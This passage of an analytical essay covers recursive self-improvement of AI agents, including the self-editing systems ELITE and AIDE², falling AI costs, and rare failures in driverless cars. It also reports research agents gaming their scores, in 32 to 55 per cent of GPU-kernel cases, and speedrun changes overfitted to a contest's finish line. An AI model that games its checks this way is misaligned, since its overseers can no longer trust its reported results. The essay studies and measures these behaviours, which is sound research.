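The note had the highest success rate in three of the four combinations of model and task set, and tied for first in the fourth. The three methods that tested their changes used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves in every combination, and testing took 75 to 94 per cent of those improvement tokens. In one case EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had, and 182 million on the 89 new tasks. Depending on the method, 24 to 64 per cent of the improvement tokens went to changes that no later task used. The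 note was the exception, since every version was used in later tasks.

The ranking is uncertain because each method went through each set of tasks only once, and a single task shifts the success rate by about a percentage point. With DeepSeek on the command-line tasks, the note beat Meta-Harness by one task. The task sets were also short, which gave improvements little time to make up for the tokens used to find them. In that same comparison, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, but testing changes after every four tasks used an average of about another 6.5 million per task. At those rates, it would never use fewer tokens overall. If it stopped making changes after the 89 tasks and the saving lasted, it would need about 1,600 more tasks to catch up. A company that improves an agent for a while and then runs it millions of times could therefore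 justify much more testing than the study suggests.

ReasoningBank did slightly worse than no learning. It relied on the model's own judgement of its attempts, whereas the simple note method used the official test results to identify failures. The methods also differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the evidence that outside feedback matters.

### Edit, test, keep

The most common way to automate improvement is to let an agent change some code, test the result, and keep the change if the score goes up. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried this on nanochat, his project for training small language models. Fortune (2026) reported that his "autoresearch" agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, but the changes also helped a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match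 OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

That is an 11 per cent saving on code that an expert had already tuned. In the five weeks before the run, Karpathy and another contributor had cut the time on the *nanochat* leaderboard from 3.04 hours to 2.02, and nearly three-quarters of that saving came from switching to a different dataset. Some programmers objected that ordinary tuning software would have found most of the agent's changes faster. Karpathy responded by running a second round, in which he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent tried some changes to the model's design as well as more tuning, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

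Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar pattern when it ran agents on another contest to train a small model efficiently. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed people to set new records in order to keep improving. One agent kept stopping, and another worked continuously but could spend hours adjusting the same settings.

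Autoresearch worked partly because its checker is fairly sound and takes little compute to run. The agent improved the training of a much smaller model and did not change itself, so this isn't recursive self-improvement.

An agent can apply the same procedure to its own scaffold. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely feasible, so later systems run tests instead. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a single agent that does the tasks and edits all of its own code, work usually divided between two agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the same year, kept an archive of its versions and used their benchmark scores to choose which to modify next.

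Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, dropped the scores. Their system, ELITE, works in rounds:

1. A model reads the code of the current scaffold and proposes seven improvements.
2. It builds each improvement into a separate copy of the scaffold.
3. It compares the working copies and combines the ideas that fit together into one new scaffold.
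4. Fixed scripts check that the new scaffold runs and can use its tools. If so, it replaces the old one.

The system never receives information about how well any version performs on real tasks. The researchers compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version partly by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

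| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time to improve | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The two older systems had used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose their changes, and their large gains there barely carried over to the other two programming benchmarks. ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro and more on the others. With a second model, some of the older systems' gains transferred, though less than ELITE's. Choosing changes by score can evidently improve performance quickly on the tested tasks without much transfer to others.

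I think ELITE mostly shows that the starting scaffold had obvious gaps, not that an agent can do without a checker. One of its combined changes let the agent read the full output of a command and see whether the command had failed. A model trained on a lot of software can recognise that kind of omission without measuring anything. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed most closely, the first accepted change raised the success rate from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The next four added only 5 percentage points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. ELITE also needed its basic checks. Without them, the success rate on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4 per cent, slightly below where it began.

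Gains can build over several changes rather than come in one early jump. When ELITE started from a more established scaffold with Claude Opus 5.5, its score rose from 71.7 per cent to 73.3 after one accepted change, 80.0 after three and 83.3 after six. This was a single run on 60 tasks, so each task was worth about 1.7 percentage points.

### AIDE²

The most direct attempt to make an AI research agent improve itself is AIDE², which Weco AI announced in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measure of the code's performance, such as the accuracy of the model it trains. The agent edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new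 version then works through the same set of tasks and gets a grade.

The tasks cover training models, writing algorithms for hard scheduling-style puzzles, and building scaffolds for other agents. While working, the research agent sees only its scores on public data. Its grade comes from private data, so it can't raise the grade just by fitting its solutions to the scores it sees. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it earns a higher grade, and every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't earn that grade by spending more.

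In the main run, which lasted eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version, AIDE₈₅, pursues several strategies at once, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and shifts its effort towards those that do well. Every five steps it takes the best solution and develops it under a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. When at least 15 per cent of its attempts crash, it adds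 the most common error messages to the prompt. Shorter prompts use less of the budget, so part of the improvement may come from fitting in more attempts.

The rise in the grade probably overstates the improvement, because picking the highest of many noisy grades tends to pick a lucky one. If 99 useless rewrites were each graded with a typical random error of 0.01, the highest grade would be about 0.025 too high. One of AIDE₈₅'s changes also repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

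Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. One was a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. In all three runs, AIDE₈₅ and an earlier version, AIDE₄₇, made the same kind of improvement to the forecasting code, while the starting agent and the human-built one each found a comparable solution at most once. These are good signs that the improvements transfer to new tasks, but AIDE₄₇ did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites helped with some kinds of work and not others.

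The eight days of machine work depended on the two years of human work, so it would be misleading to say that one beat the other. Weco's engineers had built the starting agent's tree-search method and removed other parts of the agent to make it more general. They also chose the tasks and wrote the grading rules. Most importantly, the agent that proposed the rewrites was the product of those two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7.

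An agent selected for its score might also learn to game it. The researchers tested this with GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations in a neural network. Each agent tried to speed up an isolated kernel, and the researchers then put the result into a real training program to see whether the speedup remained. The starting agent gamed the score in 55 per cent of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each in 39 per cent, and AIDE₈₅ in 32 per cent. AIDE₈₅ did so in only three fewer cases than the human-built agent.

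The hidden grades may have helped, since they favor solutions that work beyond the visible score. AIDE₈₅ also reminds its model in every coding prompt that the final score comes from data it can't see. The researchers did not establish which rewrites caused the decline, and about a third of cases still involved gaming the score, which is a lot. The code also contains at least one useless rule. It was meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found it had never changed the choice.

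### Is the improved agent better at improving itself?

AIDE₈₅ does better research than the agent it came from, but that alone would not make progress accelerate. Under Sunehag's criterion, a gain is recursive if the original system helps to produce its successor, and the successor then needs less work for a comparable further improvement or achieves a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag's stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires this to continue over successive generations, with improvement and work measured the same way throughout.

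A recursive gain requires the improved agent to be better at making further improvements. For example, if agent A needs 100 experiments to make itself 5 per cent better, the result is agent B. There is a recursive gain if B needs 60 experiments to become 5 per cent better than it already is, but not if it needs 120, even if B does everything else better than A. Being able to repeat A's improvement in fewer than 100 experiments isn't enough either, because B already has that improvement.

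Gains from needing fewer experiments per improvement can't continue indefinitely. If each improvement is the same size and takes at least one fewer experiment than the last, a process that starts at 100 experiments can have at most 99 reductions. After that, further recursive gains have to come from larger improvements.

Autoresearch does not meet the first condition, because the agent that ran the experiments stayed the same. In the closely analysed ELITE run, the first accepted change added over four times as much as the next four together. Gains therefore shrank instead of compounding, though part of the slowdown may come from running out of tasks the agent could still learn to solve. AIDE²'s main run can't settle the question, because the same human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites. Each improved version became the next code to edit, but none took over the editing. The accepted rewrites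 came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become easier for that agent to find.

The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* takes a similar view of the whole field. It found no reliable acceleration, but concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between successive changes, and the need for independent tests.

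Srikanth and colleagues tested the second condition in one experiment, which they call the "ignition test". They compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent as editors. Both started from AIDE₄₇'s code, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, which may mean that AIDE₄₇ finds improvements faster. The researchers considered the result inconclusive because there were few runs and their results varied widely.

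Passing this test would still be easier than meeting Sunehag's criterion, because both editors start from the same code and the test measures only which is the better editor. Agent B would pass easily if it needed 60 experiments where A needed 200. But B would fail Sunehag's criterion if A had needed only 100 experiments for the previous improvement and B's next one took 120 because the easy changes were gone. A full test would have to follow several generations, each editing the next, and repeat the whole sequence enough times to rule out luck. Srikanth and colleagues found even a decisive version of their simpler test too expensive, because every extra run means grading dozens of agents on a full set of research tasks.

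## How fast a first success becomes cheap

Weco AI could not afford a decisive version of its ignition test in July 2026, but a similar company may be able to within a few years, because the price of reaching a given level of AI performance usually falls quickly once a system has first reached it. Part of the drop comes from better AI systems, and part from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so a lower price alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

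### A proof that took 130 billion tokens

In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

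Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems they tried in that effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. However, the agents used a stronger internal model, whose running cost is not public.

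The agents built on earlier work by nearly 100 of them, who had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the earlier result.

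People soon found shorter proofs of the theorem. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a November paper by two mathematicians at Fudan University, simplified both the background flow and the small disturbances added to it, but it started from OpenAI's ideas. There seems to be no public report of an AI system finding the proof again at lower cost without having seen it. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Noam Brown of OpenAI called the effort a "very expensive process" and added that the cost of running AI tends to drop as companies become more efficient.

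### Grind and grasp

The Navier–Stokes proof, one of Sunehag's examples, succeeded through grind and took a lot of work. He formally defines grasp as the performance a system can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of information about the task.

The definition holds the information constant because a hint can replace work. In Sunehag's example, a program searches for the one correct string of binary digits by testing every candidate. With 20 digits, it may need 1,048,576 tests. If somebody tells it the first ten, it needs at most 1,024, although the program is no better. For the same reason, if a model had read the Navier–Stokes proof in training, reproducing it for $1,000 in 2027 would be little evidence of the model's grasp.

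Work done in advance can also reduce the computing a system needs to do a task well. A chess engine normally searches through many possible moves. Researchers have trained a neural network on the values that such a search assigns to moves, and the network plays strongly without searching. Similarly, developers train small language models on the answers of larger ones, a method called distillation. A system can also store results outside its weights. For example, a chess program can look up endgame positions in a table instead of working them out again, though building the table took a great deal of computing.

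The repair agent's bill could fall for all of these reasons at once. In this made-up case, each row adds one change to those above it:

| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $2.00 | 10% | $20.00 |
| Training makes it more dependable | $2.00 | 40% | $5.00 |
| A stored note halves the tokens it writes | $1.00 | 40% | $2.50 |
| A smaller model, taught by the larger one, takes a quarter of the computing per token | $0.25 | 40% | $0.63 |
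| Faster code gets 25% more from each chip | $0.20 | 40% | $0.50 |
| Chips give 25% more computing per dollar | $0.16 | 40% | $0.40 |

The price of the repair falls from $20 to 40 cents, making it 50 times cheaper. The first three changes cut the calculations needed by a factor of 32. Faster code does the same calculations in less time, and cheaper chips reduce only their price. An outsider who saw only the price drop could not tell these causes apart.

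### Two measures of the GPT-2 decline

The longest record of this kind is for model training time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

An April note by METR (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Parker Whitfill of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, which excludes any gains from cheaper chips. The number of calculations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves a factor of 17 to 26 from running calculations faster on the same chips, using lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient code. On a logarithmic scale, reducing the number of calculations and running them faster contributed about equally.

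METR also cites Hans Gundlach's estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The two analysts roughly agree on how fast the number of calculations fell, but their totals differ by a factor of nine. The 700-fold figure is probably too high as an estimate of the fall in either cost or the number of calculations.

Both figures are also for a model that is very small by current standards. Some methods work only at small scale, and the largest efficiency gains tend to come from methods that help more as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller measure would include what the trained model can do as well as how well it predicts text.

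### Prices at a fixed score

The best evidence on the cost of using a model comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which calculates what it cost to run whole benchmarks of science questions, competition maths and software repair between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at each score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software repair estimate is the weakest because it rests on only 21 prices.

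They then separated the causes of the price decline. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should leave sellers little profit on it, and its price should follow its cost. They divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in chip prices and attributed the remaining factor of about three a year to better algorithms, including better training data and distillation. Closed-model prices fell faster, which suggests that competition also cut sellers' profit margins. For example, a sixfold fall in price could combine a threefold gain from algorithms, a 1.3-fold gain from chips and a 1.5-fold cut in margins, and only the gain from algorithms would reflect better AI systems.

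Other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the price per token at a fixed score fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the list price of a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025. But newer models often write far more tokens per task. If a token becomes ten times cheaper and the model writes twenty times as many, the task costs twice as much. I would therefore trust the benchmark prices more. Even so, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude.

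Prices fell fastest for the levels of performance that models had reached most recently. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A hundredfold fall takes about 16 months at 31-fold a year and nearly three years at fivefold. This is good evidence that a new success soon becomes cheap, at least on benchmarks.

Over the same period, the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. If that price followed the trend on the other benchmarks, the same score would cost between $30 and $120 per task two years later.

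A price trend also leaves out results that older models could not have reached with any budget. Ten thousand copies of GPT-2, for example, would not have produced the Navier–Stokes proof however long they ran. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given score is finite only if the model can reach it, and that new models may make the most difference when spending is high.

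### What one success costs

All of these prices are for attempts, and some attempts fail. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v and it succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts before a success is 1/p. With a perfect checker, then:

expected cost of a success = (c + v) / p

When checking is expensive, a higher success rate saves far more money than cheaper attempts. If the repair agent's attempts cost $2 each, the test suite costs 50 cents to run and one attempt in ten succeeds, a good repair costs $25 on average. If an engineer has to read every attempt instead of the test suite checking it, at $30 a time, a good repair costs $320. Making the attempts ten times cheaper would reduce that only to $302, while raising the success rate to 90 per cent would reduce it to about $36.

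A poor checker makes success look cheaper than it is. The test suite described earlier passes 95 per cent of good repairs and 30 per cent of bad ones. If one attempt in ten produces a good repair, 36.5 per cent of attempts pass, so each accepted repair costs about $6.85. But only about a quarter of the accepted repairs are good, and the company doesn't know which ones. Each good repair therefore costs it about $26.

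Announcements can easily leave out the cost of failed attempts. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI had published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000. That seems to be the total, though Willison (2026) took it as the price of each. Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. If it tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $2,000 once the failures were counted. Counting everything the agents tried also raises the token cost of the Navier–Stokes effort, from $6.5 million for the problem they solved to $15 million in total.

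METR's time horizons don't measure cost. When Ord asked METR for the cost data, METR explained that the headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost.

### When an agent costs more than a person

In another July note, METR (2026) proposed a direct comparison of agents with people called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure relies on the assumption that an agent finds its best ideas early and then runs out of ideas sooner than a person would.

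METR estimated how much human work it takes to make progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight chips. The contest is separate from *nanochat*, the project on which Karpathy ran autoresearch. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. A 1 per cent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, and this figure includes the failures they remembered.

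METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, for tokens and chips together, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
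| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's. Some of the remaining changes worked only because they were fitted very closely to the contest's finishing line. However, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would waste less money. METR doubts that this would raise the horizons much, because the agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money.

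A laboratory should stop spending on the agent some time before the horizon. Once the agent's next 1 per cent costs more than $2,500, additional money achieves more if spent on a person's wages, even if the agent is still ahead overall. The experiment did not cover using AI as a tool, as most researchers do.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. These models would probably do better than the ones it tested. Prime Intellect ran a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap between a baseline and the human record, Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. Fable 5's lead is partly due to working longer, as it took nearly nine days and the others took about three each.

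### Who made the savings

The speedrun's record history is public, which makes it a rare chance to see who made a process faster. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April, METR classified every record with the help of Claude Code. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person.

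None of the four records set by agents involved a deep new idea by METR's standards, but neither did most of the human records. Shallow and moderate changes together produced a 21-fold speedup, and deeper changes account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a fault that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The history also omits how much direction the agents received and how many of their attempts failed, and it may not show when a person credited with a record had help from an AI assistant.

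Much of the speedup came from reusing work that others had already done. METR sorted the ideas by origin, and the resulting speedups multiply together:

- Contributors took some ideas directly from papers and software libraries, for a 6.7-fold speedup.
- They adapted others substantially, for a threefold speedup.
- They invented the rest during the contest, for a 1.6-fold speedup.

METR's later estimates suggest that inventing a change took about eight times as much work per 1 per cent improvement as copying one. The estimates are rough because they come largely from a language model reading the code.

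Agents can also add to this stock of reusable results by running many experiments. In May 2026, two agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) made around 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The better agent cut the number of training steps needed from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2 per cent reduction took a lot of work, but anyone can now copy the improved settings with almost no effort.

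A fall in cost is evidence of recursive self-improvement only if AI helped to achieve it and the improved system then helped to achieve the next one. In the speedrun's history through March 2026, AI helped a little with the savings, but the improved models didn't help with later ones, because they are small language models that do no research. Commercial price cuts are harder to interpret because companies don't publish how much of each saving came from using their models. That share has probably grown since these measurements.

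The amount of work needed for the next 1 per cent improvement would be a more informative figure. In the speedrun, it stayed at about 16 hours of human work while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR had expected it to rise as the easy ideas ran out, and doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range. For a recursive gain, the work needed would have to fall, and Sunehag warns against counting only human work. If agents take over the experiments, the human hours per improvement can drop while the total work, including the machines' share, increases.

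## Why rare failures take longest to remove

Engineers can't repair a fault they don't know about, and the rarest faults take longest to appear. This obstacle is separate from the slow tail of training, which arises even when the training data includes plenty of the model's own failures. It affects nearly every method described so far, because training, stored notes and most scaffold rewrites respond to failures that have been noticed.

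### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the repair agent has only four independent kinds of failure left. One spoils 1 attempt in 100, and the others spoil 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Engineers notice each kind the first time it happens and remove it for good. At the start, the agent fails on about 1.1 per cent of attempts.

A kind of failure that occurs at rate λ has a probability of (1 − λ)^n of staying hidden through n attempts. The expected failure rate after n attempts is therefore the sum, over all the kinds, of:

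λ(1 − λ)^n

The first 1,000 attempts cut the total failure rate by a factor of 24, to about 0.047 per cent. After that, each tenfold cut takes about ten times as many attempts, so the rate is 0.0046 per cent after 10,000. The term above is largest when λ is close to 1/n, so most of the remaining failures are of kinds that the agent has only just had enough attempts to encounter.

Few real systems have exactly one kind of failure at each level of rarity. The last column of the table shows an agent with one kind of failure at 1 in 100, ten kinds at 1 in 1,000, a hundred at 1 in 10,000 and a thousand at 1 in 100,000.

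| Attempts so far | Failure rate, one kind at each level | Failure rate, many rare kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0046% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

When failures are of many rare kinds, engineers remove only about two-thirds of them over 10,000 attempts, and doing so takes more than a hundred repairs.

Real software seems to lie between the two columns. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM analysed the faults in nine of the company's large products. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single installation would meet each one roughly once in 5,000 years. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures customers saw.

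All of this assumes that engineers recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice a certain kind of failure only one time in ten, they need about ten times as many attempts to find it. If their checker always passes that kind of failure, they won't find it however many attempts they run. A careless checker would have passed most of the failures on Thinkingbox.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review it takes to catch an agent's mistakes. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. For agent and clinician together to reach 76 per cent, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence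 was a better guide to its mistakes. A developer trying to remove rare failures would find them sooner in a system like Sonnet 5, even though the two systems' average scores are almost the same.

### How many successes are enough

A customer who wants a dependable agent needs evidence that it rarely fails. By the rule of three, n trials without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because an agent with failure rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of succeeding n times in a row, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n.

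To support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability, the repair agent therefore needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. For 99.99 per cent, it needs about 30,000. Each attempt costs $2 and checking it with the test suite costs another 50 cents, so the totals are $7,500 and $75,000. If an engineer has to read every repair instead, at $30 each, the totals rise to $96,000 and $960,000.

An agent that only just meets the standard will probably fail the test. With a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. A test that allows one failure is easier to pass, but needs about 4,700 attempts to support the same claim.

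The attempts also have to cover different tasks that resemble the agent's later work, since rerunning the same tasks reveals little about new kinds of fault. Even a perfect record on all 750 of Chatrath and colleagues' cases would support a claim of only about 99.6 per cent reliability.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this reasoning to safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Aviation regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a program that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again, if nothing else is known about it. They concluded that testing alone could not justify claims of such high reliability. Engineers would need other evidence, such as a proof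 that the program meets its specification, and the specification could still be wrong.

### Driverless cars from demonstration to service

Driverless cars have the longest public record of a system that became dependable long after it first worked. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, traced the first demonstrations to the 1980s. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early car from Waymo, now Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

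One perfect ride was weak evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, 30 miles without a mistake shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car averages no more than one mistake every ten miles.

Karpathy calls the work after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each further nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines, with more to go.

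Karpathy's rule is compatible with the calculation above, in which each tenfold cut in failures takes ten times as many attempts. In the example with one kind of failure at each level, every repair adds about one nine, so the repair work per nine stays constant even though discovering the next fault takes ten times as many attempts. With many rare kinds of failure, the repair work per nine grows too, so the rule could turn out to be optimistic.

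More trials need not take more calendar time if the number of cars keeps growing. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts Waymo's driverless total at 127 million miles through September 2025. The total through June 2026 was 271 million. At that growth rate, it increases tenfold in a little over two years, so each added nine of reliability could take about as long as the last. If the fleet instead kept driving 4 million miles a week, roughly its recent level, the next tenfold increase would take nearly 12 years.

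### The record on city streets

Waymo's own data through June 2026 show about 180 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. An earlier, independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, 2026). The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but both show a large advantage for Waymo.

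Waymo reported the same 82 per cent reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported it again at 220 million. The software may still have improved in between, because the count includes crashes that other drivers cause. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the human level, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it and made up nearly half of the total. Better driving presumably can't prevent every case of someone hitting a Waymo car from behind.

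Serious crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving are too few to measure precisely how much Waymo reduces them. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies three crashes instead of about 58. Because chance has a large effect on a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

### The same failure twice on freeways

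Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company suspended rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June, after more than a dozen such entries, it recalled 3,871 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes the entries to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began returning to freeways in late July, first in Phoenix.

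On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Nobody was hurt. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Rides on city streets continued.

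Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) says that Waymo had counted 11 entries into closed lanes and did not yet have a final fix.

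This case is harder than the example with four kinds of failure, where engineers remove each kind for good once they see it. "Driving into a closed lane" has at least two causes, and road crews can arrange cones, signs and lorries in many ways. What looks like one failure may be hundreds of rare ones, as in the last column of the table. The repair could also have been incomplete even for the cases that prompted it.

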